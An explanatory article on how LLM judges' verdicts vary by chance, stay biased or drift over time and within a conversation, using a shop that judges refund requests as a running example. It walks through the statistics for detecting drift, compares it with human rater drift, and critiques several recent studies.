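# Drift in language-model judgements over time and across sessions

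## What drift means for a judge that decides many cases

An LLM judge is a large language model that gives a verdict or score under stated criteria. Researchers use LLM judges to grade other models' answers, and companies use them to moderate comments, review code and settle customer claims. One judge may handle thousands of similar cases a week, and the people who rely on it usually assume that it applies the same standard on Friday as it did on Monday. Drift is a systematic change in a judge's verdicts on comparable items over time, between sessions or with case history. If a judge drifts toward approval, later claims are more likely to be approved than equally good earlier ones.

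A shop might use a model as the judge of refund requests. For each request, the shop's software sends the model a prompt (the text the model responds to) containing the refund policy, the customer's message, the order record and an instruction to answer "approve" or "deny". The judge's approval rate is the share of items in a stated set that it accepts. The choice of set matters because approving 60% of all requests in March is different from approving 60% of requests above $100.

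The model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the text it can look back on while it writes. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to a working memory. The shop can open a new window for each request, so the model sees nothing from the previous customer. Or it can keep one conversation going all day, so that request 200 comes after 199 earlier requests and their verdicts. A session is one such conversation or context window. To save money, the shop might also put twenty requests, called a batch, into one prompt and ask for all twenty verdicts in one response.

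A language model scores each possible next word, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random according to them. Temperature is a number that divides the scores before that conversion, as Real Python explains, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If "approve" scores 1 point above "deny" and no other word is possible, the model approves with probability 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2. Even temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output every time. Some users can't lower the temperature at all, because Anthropic's programming interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for Claude models released after Opus 4.6.

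The name in the shop's software may not always lead to the same model. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists snapshots behind the alias `chat-latest` on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August, each time with advice to use a different, named model in production. The name alone doesn't always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot although it has no date, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. An alias can also lead to different models in different sessions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool, listed the alias `fable` as leading to Fable 5.1 in most sessions and to Fable 5 in sessions that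 ran through its apps gateway.

### Noise, constant bias and drift

Suppose the shop submits one borderline request a hundred times, each in a new session, and gets 70 approvals. The judge then approves this request with a probability of about 0.7, and two verdicts from separate sessions disagree with a probability of about 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. An approval on Monday and a denial on Tuesday are therefore weak evidence that the judge has changed. This random variation between verdicts under the same conditions is noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) studies it by repeatedly asking the same judge the same question, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measures how often comparisons between models change when an identical judge is rerun.

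The shop cares about the judge's policy, which is the probability that the judge will approve each possible request. Drift is a change in that policy. A single verdict can't reveal the policy or show that it has drifted, just as one coin toss can't show that a coin has become biased since last week. The approval rate over many requests is more informative because it estimates the average probability of approval across those requests.

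A judge can also be consistently wrong. If the shop's own staff would approve 50% of requests and the model approves 60%, month after month, the model has a constant bias but no drift. In educational testing, how strict a judge is on average compared with other judges is called severity, and its opposite is leniency. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the most severe 189 points below. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so anyone who chose a judge by correlation would have missed the difference in severity. Severity was also largely separate from noise, since changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved no judge's average by more than 9 points.

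The shop can measure a constant bias once, by comparing the judge's verdicts with a sample of staff decisions, and adjust for it from then on. When the judge drifts, that adjustment becomes out of date, and the shop can't tell this from individual verdicts.

### Where drift can come from

Some drift comes from what the model reads. In a long conversation, the model reads earlier requests and verdicts before producing the next verdict, which may move toward what came before it (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). The same can happen when a single prompt contains a batch of requests, where a request may be judged differently in twentieth place than in first. Stored records can carry the influence across sessions. If the shop's software looks up similar past decisions and pastes them into each new prompt as precedents, a run of generous verdicts in March can influence verdicts in April,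 even though every request gets its own fresh context window.

Judgements can also drift because the service running the model changes, even when the model's name and its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for a given model ID but warns that the surrounding infrastructure, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A new model version is a larger change, whether the shop chooses it or an alias switches to it unannounced. In one real version change that *Who Drifted* (2026) examines, the newer judge was more lenient on every criterion, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) concludes that the newer of two judges may be stricter or more lenient.

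A judge's approval rate can also change when the judge has not. Suppose it approves 90% of claims for goods that arrived broken and 30% of claims from customers who changed their minds. With equal numbers of each, its approval rate is 60%. If a careless courier raises the share of breakage claims to 58%, the approval rate rises to about 65% under the same policy. On a dashboard, the judge appears to have become more lenient, but only the mix of cases has changed. The definition of drift excludes this change because it requires comparable items.

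### How many cases it takes to see a change

Suppose the shop compares its approval rate in two periods, using whatever requests came in, and wants to notice a rise from 60% to 65%. It tests at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual approximation for the number of cases needed in each period is

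n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35] / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% level and 80% power. The square brackets contain the chance variance of single verdicts in the two periods. Because the denominator is the square of the change to be detected, small changes require many cases. Detecting a rise from 60% to 61% would take about 37,500 cases per period. With 100 cases per period, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of almost 7 points, so a 5-point rise would be hard to distinguish from chance. The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent, which is doubtful if they share a conversation. Even a significant result would not rule out the courier as an explanation.

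The shop can do better by keeping 1,000 old requests and having the judge rule on the same ones again later. Suppose the results are these:

| | Approved in June | Denied in June |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved in March** | 570 | 30 |
| **Denied in March** | 80 | 320 |

The approval rate again rises from 60% to 65%. The table also gives the flip rate, which is the share of items whose verdict differs between two conditions, in either direction. Here it is (80 + 30) / 1,000, or 11%. The net shift is the change in the approval rate after opposite flips cancel, which here is (80 − 30) / 1,000, or 5 percentage points.

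The flip rate can be high even when the net shift is zero. With 55 flips in each direction, for example, the flip rate would still be 11%. Noise alone can produce that pattern. If the judge always gave the same answer on 738 of the requests and approved each of the other 262 with probability 0.7, two runs on the same afternoon would differ on about 110 requests. A high flip rate is bad for individual customers, because their refunds depend on chance, but it is not evidence that the judge has moved toward approval.

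McNemar's test measures whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. If the policy has not changed, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so 110 flips should split about 55 to 55, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The 80 flips to approval are 25 more than expected, or 4.8 standard deviations. The test statistic is the square of this number of standard deviations, which simplifies to (80 − 30)² / (80 + 30) ≈ 22.7. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would give a value of at least 22.7 about twice in a million tries.

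Repeating the same items removes the variation between different customers' cases, so the shop needs fewer requests. With flips in these proportions, about 340 fixed requests would give the same 80% power that took 1,470 fresh requests per period. If the shop also keeps its staff's verdicts on those requests unchanged, it has a reference set that the current judge can re-score, which shows whether the judge has moved closer to the staff's standard or further from it. However, if the shop re-scores every reference item in a new session, it won't detect a judge that becomes more lenient over a long conversation.

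### The human precedent

Examiners met these problems long before language models existed. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) used "rater drift" to mean that a rater gradually moves away from shared criteria within a scoring session, and "scale instability" to mean that raters apply the criteria differently from one session to another. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) describes how, over hours or days of grading, some raters' severity stays stable while others' shifts gradually. Its statistical model treats a rater's severity in each period as their severity in the previous period plus a random step, with a typical step size for each rater.

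Human raters don't all drift in the same direction. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed essay raters through five periods and found that they drifted toward the mean, which can leave the average score unchanged. Drift can also have little overall effect. In Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, raters became slightly more severe on some tasks and moderately more lenient on others, but the cumulative effect was less than one point on scales spanning more than 400 points.

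The order of cases matters too. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) reviews research on competitions, hiring and courts, where the most common finding is an advantage for whoever comes later. Studies disagree about whether a decision tends to be similar to the one before it or to contrast with it. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analysed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to randomly assigned essays from a Chinese examination. On a 20-point scale, an essay scored about 1.8 points higher if the rater's previous nine scores had all been high than if none had. Nine high scores in a row were rare. A more ordinary difference, between one and four high scores among the previous nine, raised the next score by about 0.6 points. All but seven of the raters clearly showed this tendency to score an essay like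 the ones before it, which is called assimilation.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, examined 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 American immigration judges, whose courts assign cases at random. Judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case than if they had denied it. The gap was 3.3 points when the sample excluded judges who nearly always grant or nearly always deny, and included only pairs of cases from the same day and of the same procedural type.

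The same paper finds a larger effect in an experiment with Indian loan officers, who each reviewed six real loan files per session in random order. When their pay did not depend on accuracy, officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the difference was 23 points, and it fell to 5 when pay depended on accuracy.

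Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. On this account, people expect good and bad cases to alternate more than they would by chance, so they lean toward a reversal before they have considered the next case. A private quota would also produce alternation. Under a simple quota, if a judge granted one of the last two cases, it should not matter which one. In the asylum data, however, only a grant in the latest case lowered the next applicant's chances. Contrast is harder to rule out, because a strong case that makes the next one look weak leads to the same decisions.

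Zhao and colleagues suggest that assimilation is more likely when the items resemble one another and when judges are confident or too tired to compare carefully, all of which fits essay marking. Refund requests are at least as uniform as essays. But the essay raters and asylum judges could not help remembering the previous case, while the shop can decide for each request whether to show the model the previous one.

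## Repeating the same judgement: how much change is random

When the refund shop submits the same request many times, in new sessions and with the same settings, the verdicts vary only at random. A change in verdicts over time is evidence of drift only if it is larger than this variation.

### How often the verdict changes

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks, at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the trials on a task went against the majority verdict. This share, called the flip rate in the paper, is lower than the chance that two trials disagree. If the trials split 86 to 14, two of them chosen at random disagree 24% of the time.

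The results varied widely between tasks. On the median task, only 4% to 6% of trials went against the majority verdict. The verdict never changed on about three tasks in ten, but on 28% of tasks more than a fifth of trials went against the majority. The test was hard because the two answers were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so a judge that consistently favoured whichever came first would look noisy.

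Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance; 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, or called a tie, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of those comparisons.

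The largest of these repeat studies, *Pinned and Still Unstable*, covers newer judges at temperature 0. Four models compared 5,000 answers with a fixed reference answer, ten times over. Between two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 0.13% of the items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5% to 10% depending on the benchmark. Gemini's changes came from about one item in eight, and on those items two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

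A judge's noise also depends on what it is judging. In a pilot for the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared two sibling Gemini models and changed its verdict on 2.9% of items, about twenty times its rate in the main test. The main test used an old GPT-4 model as the reference, which probably made many comparisons easier, though the verdict format also differed between the two tests. The shop therefore has to measure the noise level on its own requests instead of taking one from a published table.

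Most random changes in verdict occur in close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) covers a judge called Jev, which estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes through one set of answers, about 3% of verdicts changed at least once, and in every such case the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) argues that a changed vote may not be a fault if the judge finds two answers about equally safe. That is reasonable when the aim is to rank models, but less reassuring when a single run decides whether a customer gets a refund.

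Numerical scores also vary. Lau (2026, *Same Input, Different Scores*) had five OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models score answers from a company's chatbot ten times, on a scale from 0 to 1. Completeness scores varied more than relevance or accuracy scores. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash was steady on most questions, but its accuracy score jumped between 0 and 1 on a few. A company that used such scores to decide which complaints to send to a human could treat identical complaints differently.

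Average scores over many items vary much less than scores for single items. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score 200 outputs per task ten times for *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. The score of a single output typically had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, because random errors on different outputs largely cancelled.

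### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

Dalerci and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and fixed the seed, the number that determines the random draws, but the scores still varied. At temperature 0 the software makes no random draws and takes the most probable word, so a different output means that the word probabilities have changed.

The scores a language model calculates for each word can change because computers round numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with a machine that keeps three significant digits, so it stores 1,234 as 1,230. If the machine adds 4 to 1,230 twice, it rounds back to 1,230 each time. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it stores as 1,240. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every word it writes, so the order of addition slightly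 affects the scores.

That order depends on what other customers are sending, because a provider's server processes requests from many users together to use its hardware efficiently. Engineers call this batching too, but each request keeps its own context window, unlike the shop's batch of twenty refund requests in one prompt. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the programs that do the arithmetic divide up their sums differently depending on the size of the group. The server may process the same refund request with three others at night and with thirty at noon. It would normally return the same results for exactly the same group, but customers can't control which requests are grouped with theirs.

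These differences are tiny and matter only when two words are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small model one at a time and then in groups of 32. The model's top choice of next word changed in 62 of 32,640 places. All 62 were among the 1,405 places where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the texts one at a time again, nothing changed.

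A one-word change in a model's output can alter everything that follows. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict has hundreds of places where this can happen, compared with one for a judge that answers only "approve" or "deny".

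Routing and hardware can have similar effects. Some models route each word through only a few of their many sub-networks, and the choice can depend on which other requests are being processed in the same group. Providers also spread requests across machines, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of processors affect the output. *Pinned and Still Unstable* treats shared processing, routing and hardware differences as likely causes of the flips it found, but its experiments do not separate their effects.

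Setting the temperature to 0 usually makes judgements more consistent, though how much depends on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the share of trials that differed from the majority result fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In Lau's study, the variation almost disappeared for Gemini, shrank for the GPT models and hardly changed for the Claude models. Average scores stayed about the same.

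Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined the grader in aisev, a program for safety evaluations from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program did not set a temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied without notice. On items near the boundary between pass and fail, up to about half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 runs. With the temperature fixed at 0, one or two of seven borderline items still flipped, even when a further setting allowed only the top-scoring word. A single passing grade at temperature 0 may therefore not be repeatable, and such a grade can decide whether a model goes into use. Seven items chosen for being borderline can't show how common these flips are.

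Anyone who runs their own model can remove the remaining variation by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the group size. With that change, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. It also slows the server. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. A quick check can miss the effect of group size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens, more than half of the score gaps changed in groups of 8 or 16.

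A judge that repeats its answers isn't necessarily more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier also switched off random sampling, and their judges' accuracy on the summaries fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. These drops were no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, though Haldar and Hockenmaier see them as a trade-off between consistency and accuracy. A safer reading is that a judge without sampling gives the same one of its possible answers every time, and that answer may be wrong.

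### What repetition cures and what it leaves

The shop can ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict instead of suppressing the noise. For the borderline request that the judge approves 70% of the time, a majority vote over 11 runs raises the chance of approval to 92% and lowers the chance that two customers who submit it get different answers from 42% to 14%. But if each run has a 55% chance of approval, a majority of the 11 runs will favor approval only 63% of the time.

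In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 trials, and reaching 95% took 11. The 15 least stable tasks needed 15 trials to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%. The paper recommends a minimum of 10 trials, with 20 for published results and 50 for decisions such as releasing a model. It also suggests a plan that uses fewer trials, which is to run everything 5 to 10 times and then spend 20 to 50 trials on the items with close results. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least 5 runs, mainly so that leaderboards can publish their uncertainty. Both sets of numbers come from comparisons between two answers, so they are only a starting point for a judge that approves or denies.

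Majority voting can also improve accuracy. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary test, a vote over three runs beat the average single run by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. But voting changes how often requests are approved, as well as reducing random variation. A vote over 11 runs turns a 70% chance of approval into 92% and a 30% chance into 8%. If most of the shop's borderline requests lean toward approval, its approval rate will rise on the day it introduces voting, even though the model is the same.

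Repeating a judgement does not reduce constant bias. If each score is the true value plus a fixed bias plus noise, averaging n runs divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n but leaves the whole bias. In *MÖVE*, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 for faithfulness to the source text, and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. Ten runs would cut the noise in GPT-4o mini's score for one output from 0.043 to about 0.014, but the 0.075 gap between the judges would remain. Across the benchmark's measures, scores differed two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge.

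Repeating a judgement in the same order also fails to remove a preference for one position. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. On closely matched answers, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. When the researchers ran the whole test ten times with two smaller models, the overall rate of inconsistency hardly changed. Averaging the results from both orders addresses this problem. The effect of wording needs a separate check, because in *The Coin Flip Judge?* rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

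Measuring drift requires knowing how far the approval rate can move by chance. If a judge rules twice on the same N requests, and its verdicts are independent, the net shift between the runs has a standard deviation of √(f/N), where f is the flip rate between runs. With 1,000 requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate of 4.9%, that is 0.7 percentage points, so 95% of chance shifts would be smaller than 1.4 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate of 0.13%, 95% would be smaller than about 0.2 points. A one-point rise in the approval rate could therefore easily be noise with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but would be strong evidence of a change with Claude Haiku 4.5.

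### Why one afternoon cannot show stability over months

Suppose the shop runs its 1,000 requests ten times on a Tuesday afternoon and gets nearly the same approval rate each time. It has learned a lot about the judge's policy that afternoon. Ten more runs would make its estimate of the approval rate more precise, but they would still use the model version, server software and hardware in service that day, so they couldn't detect a later change.

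For example, the researchers ran Jev's five passes on one day through an alias for the latest version, and every reply reported version 1.13.0. The small variation between passes is therefore evidence about that version only, not about the next one the alias may point to. Even a planned comparison of versions can fail if it starts too late. *Pinned and Still Unstable* was to include an older Gemini Pro model, but the platform retired it during the study.

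A test run in a single afternoon may underestimate the noise. Runs made minutes apart can occur under similar server traffic, and a provider may return some stored answers instead of computing them again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* treats its flip rates as lower bounds because some answers may have been stored.

The term "drift" is sometimes used for random variation, which can add to the confusion. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two models 20 to 30 times and called the variation "baseline behavioural drift". At temperature 0, the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's servers and 0.09 for a Llama model on a local machine. This variation is noise, because the study does not measure change from earlier runs to later ones. The measure also counts differences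 in wording, many of which would not change a verdict.

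## Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

If the refund shop keeps one conversation open all day, the model's morning verdicts may influence its afternoon ones. Any such effect would be drift rather than noise, because it would recur whenever the conversation history was the same.

Temkit (2026) tested 12 models for an effect of earlier verdicts on later ones, and released the code and answers as chutapp's *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"). Temkit concludes that judges move toward the verdicts they have read, and that conversation history makes them more inclined to answer "no". The first conclusion is at best half right, and the second appears to be backwards.

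### The experiment

The models answered three kinds of yes/no question: whether a piece of code was production-ready, whether an online comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice. "Yes" meant approval in all three. Each kind had 21 test items, about a third clearly good, a third clearly bad and the rest ambiguous.

Each model judged every item ten times with nothing before it, as a baseline, and ten times after each of twelve prepared histories. The histories contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 other items with their answers, which were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. All of these answers were correct according to Temkit's labels. A model that completed the design made 8,190 calls at temperature 1, but Google's daily limits held Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1,470 calls and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 990. All the models together made 84,088 calls.

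For each item and history, Temkit calculated a bias score:

bias score = P(target answer | history) − P(target answer | no history)

The target answer is "yes" after a yes-heavy history and "no" after a no-heavy or balanced one. If a model answers "no" in 4 of 10 trials with no history and in 7 of 10 after a no-heavy history, the score is +0.3. After a lopsided history, a positive score means assimilation and a negative score means contrast.

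Conversation history changed the model's more frequent answer in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Some of these changes are noise, but in about 88% of the combinations the model had given the same answer in every baseline trial. Chance could easily change the more frequent answer in the other 12%. Even if it did so in half of them, that would explain only about 6 of the 15.3 percentage points.

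The effect was larger where the model was unsure. Temkit measured uncertainty by the entropy of the baseline answers, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the share of "yes". H is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The effect size d, the average bias score divided by its standard deviation, was −0.36 where the answers split about 7 to 3 or more evenly, and −0.15 where they all agreed. Verdicts on the shop's borderline requests would therefore vary more, both from noise and from whatever came earlier in the conversation.

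Those requests would be hard to pick out by eye. The model gave the same answer in every baseline trial for 79% of the items Temkit had labelled ambiguous, so a case that looks borderline to a person may not be borderline for the model.

Larger models usually showed smaller effects, but the effects did not disappear. The effect size was −0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.17 for GPT-5.2. For Anthropic's models, it was −0.22 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's models showed the opposite pattern, with −0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −0.27 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

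### Toward "yes" or toward "no"

Temkit's text describes these results as a pull toward the majority verdict that is stronger for "no" than for "yes", with even balanced histories pushing toward "no". On that account the shop's judge would become stricter once a session was under way. The average scores do not fit the description:

| History | Average bias score | Change in the chance of "yes", by the formula | Direction in Temkit's text |
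|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.11 | up 11 points | toward "no" |
| Balanced | −0.10 | up 10 points | toward "no" |
| 90% "yes" | +0.05 | up 5 points | toward "yes" |

The target answer after a no-heavy history is "no", so a score of −0.11 means "no" became 11 percentage points less common. The formula therefore implies that all three kinds of history moved the verdicts toward approval. Either Temkit described the direction correctly but printed a formula that does not match the calculation, or the formula is right and Temkit misread a negative score as meaning more "no" answers.

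The paper's list of extreme cases helps check what the minus sign means. In these cases, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five rude or inflammatory comments in all ten baseline trials and accepted them in all ten trials after a history of mostly "no" verdicts. Each case has a score of −1.00, so a minus sign here means movement toward "yes", and Temkit reads it that way in this passage too. Temkit chose these cases because their shifts were so large, so they don't show how common such shifts are.

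Temkit also recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano's answer to each of the 21 code items would begin with "Yes", a measure that does not use the bias score. This probability averaged 0.13 with no history and was higher after both yes-heavy and no-heavy histories.

The figure of 0.13 also rules out Temkit's description in one case. After 50 balanced verdicts, the same model had an average score of −0.30 on the same 21 items. That score can't mean movement toward "no", because the chance of "yes" started at about 13% and could not have fallen by 30 percentage points. Under the formula, the score means that the chance of "no" fell from about 87% to 57%, which is possible.

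The data therefore support movement toward "yes". The evidence is strongest for GPT-4.1 Nano, because the checks come from that model. For the others, it depends on whether Temkit used the same formula throughout. The files in chutapp's repository include the condition and answer for every call, so counting the "yes" answers in each condition would show whether each of the 12 models moved toward "yes".

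If this is right, the effect is a mix of assimilation and contrast. chutapp's summary of an earlier version, with 11 models, calls it assimilation. The later version says that models go along with the history when it agrees with the item's correct answer and resist when it does not. But a model that only resisted would stay at its baseline and score zero. The average score in those cases was −0.11, so the models moved away from the history's majority on average.

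Earlier verdicts had some contrast effect. Compared with a judge with no history, approval rose by 11 points after mostly rejections but by only 5 after mostly approvals. Temkit warns that the two groups of scores may not cover quite the same items. An older experiment, *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), placed either irrelevant or highly relevant documents ahead of moderately relevant ones. According to *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), documents got lower scores when they followed highly relevant ones. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) reports that successive verdicts within a batch can also depend negatively on each other.

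### Whether approval rose for a good reason

The shift was mostly in code, where the pooled score was about −0.11, compared with −0.03 for comments and −0.02 for meals. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano was very strict about code. It approved about 13% of the items, although Temkit judged about a third of them clearly good. The histories contained correct verdicts, which may have shown the model how strict it was meant to be.

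If so, the conversation history made the judge more accurate, and the judge with a fresh context was the biased one. The clearly bad items had an average score of almost zero (+0.005) across all models, which fits this explanation. But no experiment tested it directly, and the labels are weak evidence for code, because five outside raters who judged the same material agreed much less on code (alpha 0.28) than on meals (alpha 0.69).

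It is also unclear whether the models moved toward approval or just toward the word "yes". Temkit reversed the question for two models, asking "Should this code be rejected?", so that "yes" meant rejection. This could have separated the two explanations, but Temkit compared only the sizes of the shifts, not their directions. If the shift is toward the word "yes", a refund judge that answers "approve" or "deny" might not show it.

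### Five earlier cases or fifty

Temkit found that any effect of earlier verdicts was complete by the fifth case, with no gradual drift toward approval after that. The fitted slope was −0.00005 per earlier verdict (p = 0.80), which adds up to about 0.002 between the 5th verdict and the 50th.

Balanced histories were a slight exception, as their scores became more negative by about 0.05 over 45 further verdicts, which under the formula is a small additional movement toward "yes". In the first-word test, the clean levelling-off after five verdicts appeared in GPT-4.1 Nano but not in Llama 3.2 3B, the other model Temkit tried.

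To detect this drift, the shop has to compare verdicts on requests inside a session with verdicts on the same requests in a new session. If it compares the 10th request of each session with the 50th, it will find nothing, even if both verdicts have shifted. Temkit's longest history was only a quarter as long as a 200-request day.

Temkit then tested whether the position of biased verdicts matters, by putting five no-heavy verdicts at the beginning, at the end or throughout a history of 50 in which the other 45 were balanced. The average scores for code were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. These scores don't support Temkit's conclusion that five biased verdicts are enough to shift scores wherever they are placed, because the same two models scored about the same after 50 balanced verdicts (−0.30 and −0.45, an average of about −0.38).

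The score depended on whether the history contained verdicts. Temkit replaced the 50 balanced verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. The score moved from −0.30 to −0.05, which could be chance, for GPT-4.1 Nano, and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama. A long conversation about other things had some effect on Llama, the smaller open model, but earlier verdicts had a much larger one.

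### How firm the numbers are

About 7% of the answers were excluded because Temkit's software found no clear "yes" or "no" in them. The share was 22% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for Qwen3 30B, which often gave conditional answers. The overall share was also higher without a history (9.7%) than with one (6.3% to 7.4%), so the missing answers could distort the comparison between the two.

Temkit therefore recalculated the result under the two most extreme assumptions about the missing answers. The overall effect size changed from −0.17 to −0.025 under one and −0.32 under the other. Neither extreme is likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain. According to the printed formula, the assumption that gave −0.025 should have enlarged the effect, so either the two labels were swapped or this calculation used the opposite sign. Even −0.17 is hard to interpret, since it averages scores whose target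 is "yes" with scores whose target is "no".

All the results come from 63 items that Temkit wrote. Tens of thousands of calls make the measurements on those items precise, but the models may behave differently on other items. Temkit also had no people judge the items after the same histories, so we don't know whether the models are more or less affected than human reviewers. Lowering the temperature does not clearly reduce the effect. On the code items, GPT-4.1 Nano's average score after ten verdicts that were mostly "no" was −0.28 at temperatures 0.3 and 0.7 and −0.11 at 1.0, but the difference between temperatures was not statistically significant.

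### When the judge reads its own verdicts

Prepared histories separate cause from effect, but in the shop's conversation the model would read its own earlier verdicts, including wrong ones. Temkit tested this with three small models, which judged all 21 items of a kind in one conversation. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. The clearly bad items begin at position 14, so a judge with no drift would have produced much the same curve. Temkit concedes this in its appendix, although its main text presents the rise as a judge biasing itself.

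When good and bad items alternated, verdicts showed no trend with position, but their scores still differed by an average of −0.12 from those the same models gave in fresh contexts. Temkit recommends mixing good and bad items when fresh contexts are impractical. In the main experiment, however, balanced histories had about as large an effect as histories of mostly "no" verdicts. Mixing the order prevents the misleading trend that a sorted queue can create, but there is little evidence that it removes the influence of history.

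Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, using Grok-4.1-Fast to grade 50 reading reports from a graduate software course. The model graded the reports independently, and also in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, each time with all earlier reports and grades in view. They ran each arrangement three times at temperature 0 and averaged the grades.

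Grades given with history differed significantly from independent grades in both orders (p < 0.001), but the two orders did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.151). As in Temkit's result, having a history mattered more than what was in it. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether the grades went up or down, so their study cannot show drift toward leniency.

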